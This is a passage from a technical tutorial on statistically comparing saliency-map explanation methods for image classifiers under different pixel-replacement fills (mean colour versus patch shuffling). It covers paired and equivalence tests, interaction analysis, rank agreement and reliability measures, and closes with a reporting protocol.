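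| Bootstrap interval | None of its own; the tester checks whether the interval contains zero | Independent images; enough of them to represent the rest | about 0.00 to 0.06 |
| Sign-flip test | Differences are symmetric around zero | Independent images | p = 0.109 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | Differences are symmetric around zero | Independent images | p = 0.109 |

**The paired t-test** divides the average difference by its standard error, which gives 1.96 here, and compares the result with a t-distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. The 95% interval runs from −0.007 to 0.069. With eight images, the p-value is exact only if the differences follow a normal distribution. With several hundred images, the average is close to normally distributed even if the individual differences are not, unless a few images give extreme differences. A single extreme value can also hide an effect. If the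 largest difference were 0.30 instead of 0.09, the average would nearly double, but the p-value would rise to 0.17 because the standard deviation would grow by a larger factor.

**The bootstrap** draws $n$ images at random from the sample, with replacement, computes their average difference, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these averages form the interval. Each image is drawn with all its shuffles, because drawing shuffles separately would again count them as images. Comparison with the t-test's interval suggests that the bootstrap interval is too narrow for eight images. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many items and recommends it only when the sampling or the statistic is complicated.

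**The sign-flip test** works because, if differences are symmetric around zero, each one was equally likely to have the opposite sign. Eight differences have $2^8 = 256$ possible sign patterns. The observed total is 0.25, and the absolute values add up to 0.37, so a pattern totals 0.25 or more only if the absolute values of its negative differences add up to 0.06 or less. Fourteen patterns meet this condition, and another 14 total −0.25 or less, which gives $p = 28/256 = 0.109$. With more images, the tester can draw several thousand random patterns instead of listing them all. With five images, the p-value cannot be below $2/32 = 0.0625$, however large the differences are.

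**The Wilcoxon signed-rank test** works the same way but replaces the size of each difference with its rank, from 1 for the smallest to $n$ for the largest. The negative differences have ranks 1 and 5, which add up to 6. Again 14 of the 256 patterns have a total of 6 or less, so the p-value is the same. The two tests agree here only because the seven smallest sizes, in hundredths, happen to equal their ranks. If the difference of −0.05 were −0.20, the sign-flip test would give a p-value of 0.78 and the Wilcoxon test 0.25, because ranks limit the influence of one large value.

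That protection against outliers can also mislead. Suppose shuffling lowers the deletion score by 0.01 on nine images out of ten and raises it by 0.09 on the tenth, perhaps because that image shows a zebra, whose stripes survive. The average difference is zero, but with 200 images in these proportions the Wilcoxon test would decisively reject its null hypothesis. The rejection would be correct, because the differences aren't symmetric, but it wouldn't show that the average scores differ. Papers report average scores, so with a few hundred images the t-test is the natural choice. For the exact tests, symmetry is an assumption about the images. Random assignment of treatments would justify it in a clinical trial, but here every image gets both fills.

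### How large a difference matters

A small p-value doesn't mean a large difference. Grabska-Barwińska found that adding certain layers to a ResNet-50's maps made them worse, with p below 0.001 on a Wilcoxon test, but she describes the effect as not strong. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) tested explanation methods on the full ImageNet validation set and called two comparable because their scores differed by only 0.004. If the per-image differences had a standard deviation of 0.10, that difference over 50,000 images would be about nine standard errors from zero.

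The tester should therefore report the average difference and its interval in the units of the score. Dividing the average by the standard deviation of the differences gives a standardised effect, 0.69 for the eight images, but this effect depends on how many shuffles the tester averaged. With the standard deviations from the table, a true difference of 0.02 has a standardised effect of 0.17 with one shuffle and 0.20 with very many. The share of images with a positive difference, six out of eight here, helps show whether a few images produce the whole effect.

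A large p-value doesn't show that two fills are interchangeable either. To support that claim, the tester needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, they choose a margin $\delta$, the largest difference they would regard as unimportant. The null hypothesis is now that the true difference is at least $\delta$ in one direction or the other, and the tester has to reject both possibilities:

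$$\frac{\bar d + \delta}{SE} > t^* \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\bar d - \delta}{SE} < -t^*$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average difference and $t^*$ is the one-sided 5% threshold, about 1.65 in large samples. The test is the same as checking that the 90% interval lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. The tester could set the margin $\delta$ to a fraction of the smallest gap between explanation methods that matters to them.

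For the eight images, the 90% interval for the average difference runs from 0.001 to 0.062. It extends past the margin of 0.05, so the results don't establish equivalence. The t-test doesn't establish a difference at the 5% level either, so the experiment is too small. A large experiment can establish both a difference and equivalence. With 800 images, one shuffle each and an average difference of 0.010, the 95% interval runs from 0.002 to 0.018, so the fills differ, but by less than a margin of 0.02.

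The standard-error formula also gives the number of images needed. If the true difference is zero, about 290 images with one shuffle each, or 230 with five, give an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 0.02. Detecting a true difference of 0.02 with the same probability takes a similar number. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) used 256 correctly classified images from each of eight datasets, which would be roughly enough if the scores varied as much as in this example. Halving the equivalence margin, or the difference to be detected, quadruples the number of images needed.

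### Different scores for fully replaced images

A precise and highly significant difference may still tell the tester nothing about the saliency map. Every deletion curve starts at the score of the intact image, $a$, and ends at the score of the fully replaced image, $b$. If $g$ is the area under the curve after rescaling it to run from 1 to 0, the deletion score is

$$A = b + (a-b)\,g$$

Suppose $a$ is 0.90 and a map has $g = 0.30$ with either fill. Mean colour leaves no evidence for the class, so $b$ is 0 and the deletion score is 0.27. Shuffling whole patches leaves recognisable parts, so $b$ is 0.20 and the score is 0.41. The map is equally good in both tests at finding what the fill can destroy, and the 0.14 difference comes entirely from the endpoint $b$. This difference is still a good reason not to compare a mean-colour score from one paper with a shuffled score from another.

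Endpoint normalisation recovers $g$ by computing $(A-b)/(a-b)$. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (2022) normalises each heart recording separately, setting the original recording's probability to 1 and the fully altered recording's to 0. It replaces each short window with its average, the equivalent of the patch mean, because this erases detail but keeps the typical shape of the signal.

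Normalising each example separately is risky with a fill that keeps so much, because $a$ and $b$ can be close together. If an image scores 0.90 intact and 0.85 fully replaced, a change of 0.01 in its deletion score changes the normalised score by 0.20. If the fully replaced image scored zero instead, the same change would change the normalised score by only 0.011. A few images that the fill hardly affects could therefore dominate the average. If the fully replaced image scores higher than the original, normalising reverses the direction of the score.

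*Restricting the Flow* avoids most of this by using averages over the whole validation set for both endpoints. The tester then needs one $a$ for the network and one $b$ for each fill. Because $b$ is an estimate, the standard error of the $d_i$ no longer covers all the uncertainty. A bootstrap that recomputes both endpoints in every resample does cover it, and Miller would allow a bootstrap for a complicated statistic like this ratio.

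If the test stops early, the curve never reaches $b$. Gevaert and colleagues, for example, remove at most 15% of the pixels to limit the effect of out-of-distribution images. Normalising such a curve requires a separate run on the fully replaced image.

### Subtracting a random-order control

Endpoint normalisation corrects only for where the curve starts and ends. It can't correct for a fill that damages predictions quickly whichever patches the tester removes, as scattered grey squares do to some ResNet-50s. The random-order control measures this damage directly. The tester removes patches from the same images in random orders, with the same patch size and fill, and subtracts the map's deletion score from the control's.

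The table adds such a control to the example. The last column shows a fragile network whose confidence drops as soon as grey squares appear. Patch shuffling affects this network as shown in the middle column.

| | Mean colour | Patch shuffling | Mean colour, fragile network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully replaced image | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Deletion score of the map | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Deletion score of the control | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.225 |
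| Map after endpoint normalisation | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Control minus map | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.045 |
| Control minus map, divided by $a-b$ | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

On the fragile network, endpoint normalisation makes the map look better with mean colour (0.20) than with patch shuffling (0.30). Subtracting the random-removal control shows that the map barely improves on random removal with mean colour. However, subtraction also gives different scores in the first two columns (0.18 and 0.14), even though the map does equally well under both fills, because the fill that leaves more evidence behind leaves less room for any map to show a gain. Dividing the gain by $a-b$ corrects for this.

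The score in *Restricting the Flow* similarly combines both corrections by rescaling the least-first and most-first deletion curves and taking the area between them. Subtracting one curve from the other cancels $b$, so the rescaling only divides the gap between them by $a-b$. Random maps score 0.000 on both networks tested, as they would without rescaling.

*EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) divides by the control instead of subtracting it, so the random curve always equals one. The paper tests six explanation methods on 5,000 small CIFAR-10 images, replacing pixels with the mean of each colour channel. It measures accuracy, and guessing among ten classes is right about 10% of the time, so the divisor stays well above zero. On ImageNet, the probability of one class among a thousand can fall close to zero, and small errors in the control would then produce very large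 ratios.

With an ordinary ResNet-18, Grad-CAM did worse than random on deletion but was the only method that beat random on insertion. Both tests stopped at 45% of the pixels, so the deletion images kept at least 55% of the original, the insertion images showed at most 45%, and the tests had no stage in common. A map can do well at one stage and badly at another, so these results need not conflict, although Nielsen and colleagues take them as a sign that the two tests contradict each other and may be unreliable.

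The control may also have been unfair, because it ranked pixels by random noise and scattered removals can do more damage than connected ones. If Grad-CAM's top pixels lay closer together, Grad-CAM could score worse than random order on deletion and better on insertion without identifying important pixels any better or worse than the other methods.

### Controls that use maps from other images

A fairer control has the same texture as the map under test. Grabska-Barwińska uses maps that the same explanation method made for other images. For example, the test might remove pixels from a goldfish picture in the order given by a map made for a truck. The swapped map is as smooth or as scattered as the real one but contains no information about where the goldfish is, so the real map's gain over it measures how well the real map fits this image.

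In her tests, she removed pixels until the network changed its prediction, then recorded how much of the image's signal she had removed. On VGG-16, an older convolutional network, removing the most important pixels first changed the prediction after about 4% of the signal was gone, whichever method had made the map. Removing the least important pixels first gave a different result for which methods were best. After she subtracted the results for swapped maps, the two orders largely agreed.

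Her way of measuring signal wouldn't work for shuffling. It compares the length of the altered image, as a list of pixel values, with that of the original:

$$e = 1 - \frac{\lVert x_{\text{altered}}\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

Blacking out pixels reduces the list's length in this sense, but rearranging them leaves it unchanged, so $e$ would be zero for a completely shuffled image. A tester could count pixels instead, as Gevaert and colleagues do. Their score is the smallest number of removals that changes the prediction, so it is undefined for an image whose prediction stays the same after a complete patch shuffle. The swapped-map control works equally well with areas under the curve.

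Swapped maps can locate the subject too well, or disrupt the prediction too much, to be a good control. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a map made for a truck will often also cover a goldfish in another picture, and subtracting its score then understates what the real map achieves. With a mean-colour fill, the truck's map could also leave a truck-shaped grey area in the goldfish picture and push the network towards "truck". Running both a random-order and a swapped-map control would show whether the conclusion depends on either problem.

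The comparison between fills then uses one number per image again. With $C$ for the control's deletion score, averaged over several random orders or swapped maps,

$$g_i = \left(C_i^{\text{shuffle}} - A_i^{\text{shuffle}}\right) - \left(C_i^{\text{mean}} - A_i^{\text{mean}}\right)$$

is positive if the map gains more over the control with shuffling. The tester can apply the same tests and the same equivalence margin to $g_i$ as to $d_i$, after dividing each gain by the average $a-b$ for its fill if the endpoints differ. Using the same random orders or swapped maps for both fills removes some of the noise. If every map also serves as a swap equally often, no single odd map can influence many images at once.

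## Testing whether the comparison of explanation methods depends on the replacement

A replacement changes the comparison between two explanation methods only if it changes the gap between their scores. Statisticians call such a change an interaction between the explanation method and the replacement.

### The difference of differences

Let $A_i^{\text{mean}}$ be the deletion score of method A's map for image $i$ with mean colour, and use the same notation for method B and for shuffling. The interaction for that image is

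$$t_i = \left(A_i^{\text{shuffle}} - B_i^{\text{shuffle}}\right) - \left(A_i^{\text{mean}} - B_i^{\text{mean}}\right)$$

A positive $t_i$ means that A does worse relative to B with shuffling than with mean-colour replacement. If a fill affects both maps equally, the effect cancels out. A random-order control also cancels out if the tester subtracts the same one from both. The comparison of gains at the end of the last section has the same form, with the control in place of method B. If the tester averages several shuffles per image, both maps should get the same shuffles, so that an unusual arrangement affects both.

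The table shows an invented experiment on 400 images. In the last row, $z$ is the average divided by its standard error.

| | Mean colour | Shuffling | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Method B | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| A minus B | −0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Standard deviation of the row above | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Standard error | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.015 |
| $z$ | −3.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 |

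The interaction is 0.06 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.09, p = 0.00006), so the comparison of A with B depends on the replacement. A has a clear lead with mean colour (p = 0.001). B's lead with shuffling is much less certain (95% interval −0.005 to 0.045, p = 0.11).

### Dependence without a reversal

These results show that A loses most or all of its lead with shuffling, but they don't show that B is better with shuffling. Claiming a reversal requires two significant leads in opposite directions, so the p-value for a reversal is the larger of the two leads' p-values, 0.11. This claim needs no correction for running two tests, because both must be significant.

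Reversals usually take more data to detect than interactions. If the true values equal those in the table, an 80% chance of detecting the interaction requires about 200 images, while the same chance of detecting B's lead under shuffling requires about 1,200.

Methods with similar scores also swap places easily by chance. The standard deviations in the table imply a correlation of only 0.28 between the two differences. If A and B were equally good under both fills, A would score higher with one fill and B with the other in about 41% of such experiments.

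An interaction can also come from a change of scale. Suppose the class probability falls by 0.90 over the whole test with mean colour, but only by 0.70 with patch shuffling. A lead of 0.04 would then shrink to about 0.03 even if each map did equally well in both tests. Dividing each lead by the average fall for that replacement, as with the gains over a control, removes this effect. A change of scale can't explain a reversal in which method leads.

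### Significant with one fill but not with the other

A common shortcut is to test A against B separately under each fill and compare the p-values, but this can mislead. Suppose A leads by 0.03 with mean colour and by 0.02 with shuffling, with the same standard errors as before. The first lead is significant (z = 2.4, p = 0.02) and the second isn't (z = 1.6, p = 0.11). But the leads differ by only 0.01, and the interaction isn't significant (z = 0.67, p = 0.50), so the experiment gives no good reason to think that A's advantage depends on the fill.

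The shortcut can also miss a real interaction. If A leads by 0.10 with mean colour and by 0.03 with shuffling, both leads are significant and in the same direction, but A's lead is 70% smaller with shuffling. This interaction of 0.07 has a $z$ of 4.7.

### Many methods and many tests

With more than two methods, the tester can start with one overall test. The Friedman test ranks $m$ methods on each of $n$ images and checks whether their average ranks $\bar R_j$ differ by more than chance:

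$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12n}{m(m+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\bar R_j - \frac{m+1}{2}\right)^2$$

For large $n$, the tester compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom. If the ranks come from the scores under one fill, the test shows only whether the methods differ under that fill. A tester who ran it once per fill and compared the p-values would repeat the mistake above. To test the interaction, the tester should rank the methods on each image by their change in score, which is the score under shuffling minus the score under mean colour. If the fill affects all methods alike, each method is equally likely to have the largest change on any image.

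Suppose the changes for three methods have average ranks of 2.2, 1.9 and 1.9 over 400 images. The formula gives 24, with a p-value of about 0.000006, so the fill affects at least one method differently. The tester then computes $t_i$ for each pair to find which methods differ and by how much.

Twelve methods form 66 pairs, so testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about three significant interactions on average even if the fill had no effect on any comparison. Holm's correction keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/66, the next with 0.05/65, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. The interaction in the example (p = 0.00006) would pass the strictest threshold, 0.00076, but A's lead with mean colour (p = 0.001) would not.

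The correction is smaller when the question requires fewer comparisons. A team comparing its one new method with eleven others needs 11 tests instead of 66, and the strictest threshold is then 0.0045. The team has to choose these comparisons in advance, because picking the most striking swap out of 66 and testing only that one would defeat the correction.

### A mixed model

A mixed model can analyse all methods, fills and images together. For image $i$, method $j$ and fill $f$, it describes the score as

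$$y_{ijf} = \mu + \alpha_j + \beta_f + \gamma_{jf} + u_i + v_{ij} + w_{if} + \varepsilon_{ijf}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_j$ is the effect of the method, $\beta_f$ is the effect of the fill, and $\gamma_{jf}$ is the interaction between them. The random effects $u_i$, $v_{ij}$ and $w_{if}$ differ between images. Some images have high scores with every method and fill ($u_i$), some suit a particular method ($v_{ij}$), and some have scores that change a lot with a particular fill ($w_{if}$). The last term is the remaining noise. To test the interaction, the tester fits the model with and without $\gamma_{jf}$ and checks whether the term improves the fit by more than chance would.

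Many analyses include only $u_i$, which can give the wrong standard errors. If $w_{if}$ has a standard deviation of 0.15 in the example, perhaps because shuffling hardly affects zebras but makes clocks unrecognisable, the simpler model gives the interaction a standard error of 0.021 instead of 0.015. The interaction's $z$ falls from 4.0 to 2.9 because the model treats differences in how the fill affects each image as noise in the comparison of methods.

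For two methods and two fills with complete data, the full model is unnecessary because it gives the same answer as averaging $t_i$. It is more useful when some scores are missing or the experiment covers several networks. Leaving out $\gamma_{jf}$ would be a serious mistake, because the model would then estimate a single average lead of 0.01 for A, which is not accurate for either fill.

### Agreement between whole rankings

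Stassin and colleagues used Kendall's τ to compare rankings under different fills and tested the τ values for significance with Holm's correction. Their null hypothesis was that the two rankings are unrelated, so a significant result shows only that the rankings agree better than random ones would. With twelve methods, a τ of 0.45 is significant in a single test, even though the two rankings order about 18 of the 66 pairs of methods differently. Stassin and colleagues therefore treat two scores as possibly redundant only if τ exceeds 0.9.

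Kendall's $W$ extends the comparison to several rankings. With $F$ fills, $m$ methods and $R_j$ for the sum of method $j$'s ranks,

$$W = \frac{12}{F^2(m^3-m)}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(R_j-\frac{F(m+1)}{2}\right)^2$$

Kendall's $W$ is 1 if all fills give the same ranking. Suppose three fills rank four methods as (1, 2, 3, 4), (1, 3, 2, 4) and (2, 1, 3, 4). The rank sums are 4, 6, 8 and 12, and $W$ is 0.78. Unrelated rankings from $F$ fills give an average $W$ of $1/F$, so a value of 0.5 is no more agreement than chance if there are two fills, but considerable agreement if there are eleven.

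$W$ can also hide the disagreement that matters here, between shuffling and the other fills. If ten fills give the same ranking and shuffling gives exactly the reverse, $W$ is still 0.67. A table of τ for each pair of fills would show this disagreement.

Both measures depend on which methods the tester includes. Adding a few very poor methods that always come last raises the agreement without making the order of the good ones more stable. Both also give the same weight to a swap between two methods with nearly equal scores as to a swap between two with very different scores. They can supplement the interaction tests but not replace them.

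### How much of the disagreement is sampling noise

Two rankings can disagree even under the same fill if they come from different images. To measure this, the tester can split the images at random into two halves and rank the methods on each half with mean colour. The τ between those rankings shows how much agreement to expect when only the images change. The tester does the same for shuffling, then compares the mean-colour ranking from one half with the shuffled ranking from the other. Averaging each τ over many random splits makes the results steadier.

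The comparison between fills also has to use a different half of the images for each fill. If both fills used the same images, an image that happens to favour RISE would favour it in both rankings. This would inflate the agreement between fills relative to the agreement between separate halves.

Suppose twelve methods give these results:

| Comparison | Average τ | Pairs in disagreement, out of 66 |
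|---|---|---|
| Mean colour, one half against the other | 0.85 | 5 |
| Shuffling, one half against the other | 0.79 | 7 |
| Mean colour on one half, shuffling on the other | 0.60 | 13 |

Sampling noise alone would produce about six of the 13 disagreements, so roughly seven come from the change of fill. If the last τ had been 0.80, the different rankings would not have been evidence that the fill mattered.

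A formal test of this resembles the sign-flip test. For each image and fill, the tester subtracts the average score over all methods from each method's score, then swaps the two fills' sets of scores on a random selection of images and recomputes τ between the two full rankings. Repeating this several thousand times gives the values of τ to expect if the choice between mean colour and shuffling made no difference. If the real τ is lower than 95% of these values, the ranking depends on the fill.

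Neither Picard and colleagues nor Stassin and colleagues ran this check when they compared fills. The high agreement that Stassin and colleagues found with patches is still easier to interpret than the low agreement with single pixels, because it means that neither noise nor the choice among their four fills could have had much effect.

### An early study of reliability

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020) compared replacing pixels with the dataset mean and replacing them with random colours, using measures of reliability from psychological testing. They trained a small convolutional network on the 32×32-pixel images of CIFAR-10 and used all 10,000 test images. They replaced up to 100 single pixels in each image, about a tenth of the total. They compared an edge detector, which ignores the network, and four explanation methods: sensitivity analysis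 (the size of the gradient), Gradient × Input, a version of SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the class score back through the network.

Removing the most important pixels first put Gradient × Input at the top of the ranking when the pixels were replaced with the dataset mean, and SHAP at the top when they were replaced with random colours. Removing the least important pixels first gave the same ranking under both fills. This ranking was the reverse of the first one, and the edge detector did well.

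As an explanation, they suggest that setting every pixel along an edge to the mean colour changes the edge's contrast without removing the edge, while random colours break it up. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition both favour edges, and they scored better with random colours when the most important pixels were replaced first. Shuffling single pixels across the image should also break up edges, though it uses the image's own colours.

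Tomsett and colleagues didn't test the interaction between explanation method and replacement. With 10,000 images, the confidence intervals around their average scores were barely visible, so the change at the top of the ranking is unlikely to be sampling noise. But it comes from one small network, and they say their results show what can happen, not what generally happens.

They also measured whether different images rank the methods in the same way, using Krippendorff's α:

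$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. α is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for random rankings. The table shows α for the four explanation methods without the edge detector.

| Removal order | Pixels removed | Dataset mean | Random colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 20 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
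| Most important first | 100 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least important first | 20 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Least important first | 100 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Values of α below 0.65 are often considered unreliable, and every value in the table is well below that. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that the randomness of the colours lowered α when removing the most important pixels first. Shuffling would have the same problem, and averaging several shuffles per image should reduce it. Randomness can't explain why random colours gave higher values when removing the least important pixels first, a result they found hard to understand.

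### Rankings for one image and rankings for the average

Tomsett and colleagues conclude that such scores won't rank saliency maps consistently on new images. That holds for individual images, but the average ranking can still be reliable when α is low. With two methods and many images, α is approximately $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of images on which the more successful method wins. That method wins on about 68% of images when α is 0.13, 80% when α is 0.37, and 90% when α is 0.65.

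In the example with methods A and B, A leads by an average of 0.04 with mean colour, and the differences across images have a standard deviation of 0.25. If the differences follow a normal distribution, A wins on only 56% of images and α is about 0.02. The average lead is still clear, with a $z$ of 3.2, because 400 images are enough to detect a small advantage.

The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how well the average ranks from two separate sets of $n$ images would agree:

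$$\frac{n\alpha}{1+(n-1)\alpha}$$

With an α of 0.13, the result is 0.79 for 25 images and 0.98 for 400. A researcher recommending a method for general use can therefore rely on average scores even when α is low, but someone choosing a map for one particular X-ray can't.

α also doesn't measure agreement between fills. Mean colour and shuffling could each rank the methods identically on every image, with an α of 1 for both, and still give opposite rankings. Tomsett and colleagues did compare their fills directly, but within each method. The correlation between an image's score with the dataset mean and its score with random colours ranged from 0.57 to 0.77. This shows that the same images tend to score high under both fills, not that the methods keep their order.

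### Later work on reliability

Several later studies adopted α, including the benchmark by Gevaert and colleagues, which calls it ranking consistency. Fresz, Loercher and Huber applied it to a test that needs no replacement in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024). They arranged four photographs in a square, two of them from the target class, and measured how much of a map's positive importance fell on those two. With a ResNet-50, α reached 0.88 for mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 for mosaics from all ImageNet classes. With VGG-11, an older network, it stayed below 0.6.

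These values are much higher than those in the 2020 study, so consistent rankings are possible on some tests. This doesn't prove that the fill caused the earlier inconsistency, because the two studies used different networks, methods and scores. Fresz and colleagues also point out that, on their test, a map with all its importance on a single pixel of the correct photograph would get a perfect score without explaining anything.

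Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, tried to raise α by changing how the network learns. They compared twelve explanation methods with eight scores on five datasets. Their deletion score used black patches and their insertion score used blur. When they trained a ResNet-50 partly on masked images, with a loss function that discourages overconfidence, α rose by an average of 0.07. On photographs of cars, it rose from 0.07 to 0.36 for one score but fell from 0.61 to 0.50 for another. The average gain suggests that images unfamiliar to the network cause some of the inconsistency, so familiarity with one fill could make rankings under that fill look more reliable than those under another.

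They also estimated what share of their images a tester needs for the top method to stay on top with 95% probability. The new training cut this share from 47% to 29% for methods in the Grad-CAM family, but raised it from 70% to 76% for RISE, Occlusion and similar methods.

Their significance tests contain a mistake that would be easy to repeat when comparing two fills. They drew 5,000 bootstrap samples for each way of training, computed α for each sample, and then ran a t-test or a similar test on the two sets of 5,000 values. This treats repeated draws as new data, as does counting every shuffle as a separate image, so drawing enough of them makes any difference significant. With 5,000, the threshold for significance is about 70 times too low. The correct procedure is to compute the difference in α in each bootstrap sample, using the same images for both conditions, and check whether the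 middle 95% of these differences excludes zero.

### What a test under one replacement leaves open

Recent papers on new explanation methods often report a significance test under a single fill. In *What Helps—and What Hurts*, Su and Luo (2026) introduce BiCAM, a method for vision transformers that keeps evidence against a class as well as evidence for it. They removed each picture's 196 patches one at a time by setting them to zero, and computed SRG (insertion minus deletion), which they call faithfulness. BiCAM scored 0.382 on ImageNet, compared with 0.369 for its closest competitor, AGCAM. They report Wilcoxon signed-rank tests with p below 0.001 and conclude that BiCAM significantly outperforms all its competitors on all three datasets.

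The low p-value makes it unlikely that chance alone produced the advantage under this fill, but it is not evidence about other fills. BiCAM's lead over AGCAM is 0.013, so an interaction of that size would be enough to erase it. In the experiments by Blücher and colleagues, a mismatch between a map's fill and the test's fill worsened scores by up to 0.07, although that effect may not apply to BiCAM because it doesn't hide any patches. If the interaction had a standard deviation of 0.30, as in the invented example, detecting an interaction of 0.013 would take more than 4,000 images.

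On deletion alone, AGCAM did slightly better than BiCAM (0.161 against 0.165). BiCAM's lead in the combined score comes entirely from the test that removes the least important patches first.

Some papers compare the spread of scores instead of testing a difference. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports an average lead of 0.44% for its method and notes that the middle half of its scores overlaps substantially with that of the strongest competitor. This overlap is weak evidence on whether the lead is real. If scores vary between images with a standard deviation of 0.20, the middle half of a normal distribution is about 0.27 wide. The distributions for A and B in the example would then overlap almost completely despite A's clear lead, because the spread reflects differences between images, which a paired comparison removes.

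### A reporting protocol

Tomsett and colleagues recommended that anyone proposing a score with several possible versions, such as mean and random colours, should analyse how the versions differ. A tester could do this for mean colour and shuffling as follows.

1. Choose the fills, the explanation methods and the main comparisons before computing any scores. Include a close relative of each fill, such as a slightly different grey and a second set of shuffles. Another option for pixel shuffling is Gaussian noise with the picture's own mean and variance, which Møller and colleagues list as a possible fill.
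2. Describe each fill fully. For mean colour, state which average it is and give its value before normalisation. For shuffling, state what moves, how far, where the new content comes from, whether pieces can stay in place, and how many shuffles each image gets.
3. State the patch size, the number of steps, the stopping point, and whether the curve shows probabilities or logits.
4. Make each saliency map once and use it with every fill. Name any fill that the explanation method itself uses.
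5. For each fill, report the scores of the intact image, the fully replaced image and the random-order control.
6. For each main comparison, report the lead under each fill and the interaction, all with 95% intervals. Count images, not shuffles or bootstrap samples. Correct the p-values with Holm's method and state the number of tests.
7. Claim a reversal only if both leads are significant and in opposite directions.
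8. For whole rankings, report τ between the fills alongside τ between random halves of the images under each fill.
9. Report the share of images on which each method wins, so that readers can see how far the average applies to a single image.
10. Publish the scores for each image, method and fill. Other researchers can then compute interactions that the paper doesn't cover.

For methods A and B, a report could read: "A leads B by 0.04 with the dataset mean (95% interval 0.015 to 0.065). With pixel shuffling, B leads by 0.02 (−0.005 to 0.045). The gap changes by 0.06 (0.03 to 0.09), so the comparison depends on the replacement. However, the experiment does not show which method is better with shuffling."
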